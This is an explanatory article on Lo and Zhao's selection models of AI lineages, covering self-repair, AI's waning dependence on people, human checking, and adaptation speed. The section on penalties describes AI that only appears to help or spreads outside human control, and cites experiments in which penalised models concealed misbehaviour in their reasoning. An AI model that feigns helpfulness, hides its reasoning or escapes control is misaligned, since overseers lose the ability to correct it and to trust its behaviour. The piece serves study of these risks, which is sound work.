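With self-repair, the outcome may depend on luck. A growing human population can restore more instances, which makes helping more valuable and lets the population grow further. A shrinking population reverses this process. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point with different random failures. In 52% of them, helpful behaviour reached the required share within ten human generations. In one run that went well for people, five failures in the first human generation held AI back while the human population grew. Another run went badly because AI had only one failure and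 multiplied too fast.

The model assumes that self-directed AI harms people, without specifying how. An AI company that reinvests all its profits might raise the price of electricity, but it might also make medicine cheaper. The model also measures human survival by population, not dominance.

### How AI could stop depending on people

Lineages can protect themselves with backups instead of relying on people to restore them. Suppose a lineage has to choose between using resources to help people and using them for its own backups. For each unit of growth given up, helping brings r × hH ÷ c units of restoration after a failure. With 90% accuracy, a growth loss of a tenth and a human capacity of 1, that is 8 units. If backups bring more than 8, selection favours putting everything into backups, and helpful behaviour drops abruptly to zero. People can raise this threshold by restoring more instances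 or by targeting them more accurately.

AI's dependence on people can also weaken without any new technology. Suppose people have a fixed capacity for repairs, and self-repair starts at 1% of the human capacity available to each instance. If the AI population grows a little more than sixfold, each instance's share of human help shrinks enough for self-repair to pass the 6% limit. Helpful behaviour is then lost permanently if AI can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, later failures may reduce the AI population enough for it to return. This dilution affects help such as replacement chips much more than software patches, because a patch can repair a million copies as easily as one.

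### Whether people would keep rewarding helpful AI

Finding out which AI systems are helpful takes effort, but everyone may benefit from the result. Lo and Zhao treat the willingness to make this effort as a heritable human trait. If the benefits are shared equally, people who don't make the effort have more descendants, and the trait dies out.

Even if careful people gain something extra, there may be too few of them for carefulness to survive. Suppose they never make a mistake and everyone else chooses at random. With the failure rate and cost used above and no self-repair, selection favours helpful behaviour only when more than 71% of people are careful. Below that level, careful people bear the cost without any benefit. Somewhere above it, the benefit starts to exceed the cost, and carefulness can spread.

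Checking AI systems probably has little effect on how many children people have, and selection among human families would take centuries anyway. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real responses also depend on institutions. A government could pay inspectors out of taxes, which would spread the cost as widely as the benefit. But companies and countries face the same temptation to leave checking to others, and can give in to it within a few years.

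To restrict AI, people also need to be able to manage without it. In a related model, independent skills put their owners at a disadvantage in normal times but let them survive when AI fails. The favoured share of independent people is the chance of a failure in one human generation divided by the size of that disadvantage. If the chance is 10% and the disadvantage is 30%, a third of people stay independent. If AI becomes ten times as reliable, the share falls to one in 30. More reliable AI could therefore leave people less able to control it.

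### When penalties backfire

While people still control which AI systems spread, they can penalise those that seem self-directed. Lo and Zhao compare four ways in which AI might respond: ignoring the penalty, helping people, only appearing to help, and spreading through channels that people don't control. The table shows growth relative to an unpenalised self-directed system, when evaluators misjudge one system in ten. A penalty of 0.3 removes 30% of the growth of any system that evaluators judge to be self-directed. Helping reduces growth by 10%, appearing to help by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%.

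| Response | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the penalty | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Helping | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Appearing to help | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escaping control | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

In this example, helpful AI wins only if the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. A smaller penalty is less of a disadvantage than helping. A larger one hurts the helpful systems that evaluators misjudge, so it favours systems that convincingly pretend to help. If evaluators made half as many mistakes and nothing else changed, helpful AI would win under any penalty above about 0.11.

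There is some evidence that penalties can teach AI to hide bad behaviour. Lo and Zhao cite experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised AI models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but concealed it. This supports the idea that appearing to help can be an advantage, but it does not show lineages competing, because the behaviour came from training within particular models.

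Even if a penalty works, its effect may not last once people lose control over which systems spread. Suppose helping reduces growth by 5%, people restore instances at random, and failures are rare. Over 50 AI generations, the ratio of always-helpful to self-directed instances falls to about 8% of its starting value.

### How fast AI could adapt

Selection may take a very long time to reach the outcomes in these models. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of what happens after people lose control, selection typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to approach the favoured share, or 12 to 45 human generations if each contains 50 AI generations. The average share of helpful behaviour was at least 0.87 during the first human generation, even in a case where it eventually fell to 0.20. Most of their results about human survival assume that AI adjusts immediately.

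AI might change much faster if it doesn't have to wait for selection. In their companion paper, Lo and Zhao compare three ways for a population to adapt after its environment changes. In Darwinian evolution, behaviour stays fixed within each lineage, and the better lineage gradually replaces the others. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution, individuals also generate several variants of themselves, choosing how many to try, and keep the best one.

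In their example, individuals choose between two actions, and only those who choose the one that suits current conditions leave offspring. A lineage does best by matching its choices to the odds, so if the first action works 60% of the time, 60% of its members should choose it. The first action's odds have just risen from 40% to 60%, and only one individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage in which 60% already choose it. Learning closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation. A new variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half, before learning begins.

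Lo and Zhao measured how many generations it took to recover 99% of the growth that the population was losing through outdated behaviour. Darwinian evolution needed about 145 generations, Lamarckian evolution 22, and agent-directed evolution 6.2 with one variant per generation. Ten variants reduced this only to 3.9. However, Darwinian evolution would be faster than Lamarckian evolution in the long run if learning closed less than about 8% of the gap in each generation.

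At 28 years each, 145 human generations would take about 4,000 years, while six AI generations would take 1.5 to six years. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because people also learn and pass on what they know. But it shows that AI could gain speed both from shorter generations and from changing more in each one.

Fast adaptation is useful only if the variants are judged by the right standard. Suppose an evaluator in the example wrongly aims for 55% instead of 60%. More variants then bring the population to 55% sooner, and its measured performance keeps improving. Selection can still correct the mistake, because the rare lineage that chooses correctly grows about 0.5% faster per generation. But at that rate it would need roughly 1,800 generations to catch up, or 450 years if each generation takes three months.

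### Which numbers are assumptions

Almost every number in these models is an assumption. The main exception is the number of AI generations per human generation, which Lo and Zhao based roughly on the lengths of training cycles and human generations. Nobody has a record of failures that would eliminate all the unrestored instances of an AI lineage, so the 2% chance is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the cost of helping, the accuracy of human targeting, AI's capacity for self-repair, or AI's effects on human population growth in the form the model needs. The learning speeds in the companion paper are also assumptions, as is the rule that every variant moves towards its target.

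Lo and Zhao tested how much their results depended on the values they chose by drawing 400,000 combinations from wide ranges. For example, the chance of failure ranged from 0.1% to 5% per generation, and the cost of helping from 2% to 50%. With no self-repair and no rewards in normal times, selection favoured enough helpful behaviour for humans to survive in only 2.4% of the combinations. Adding a reward worth 20% of normal growth raised this to 36.4%. When they instead set self-repair at 10% of human capacity, selection favoured no helpful behaviour in 95% of the combinations.

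These percentages depend on the ranges that Lo and Zhao chose, so they are not probabilities of human survival. But they can be used to identify what would be worth measuring. AI companies could record how often a single fault disables every copy of a model, how much human work it takes to restore the copies, and whether the most useful systems come back first.
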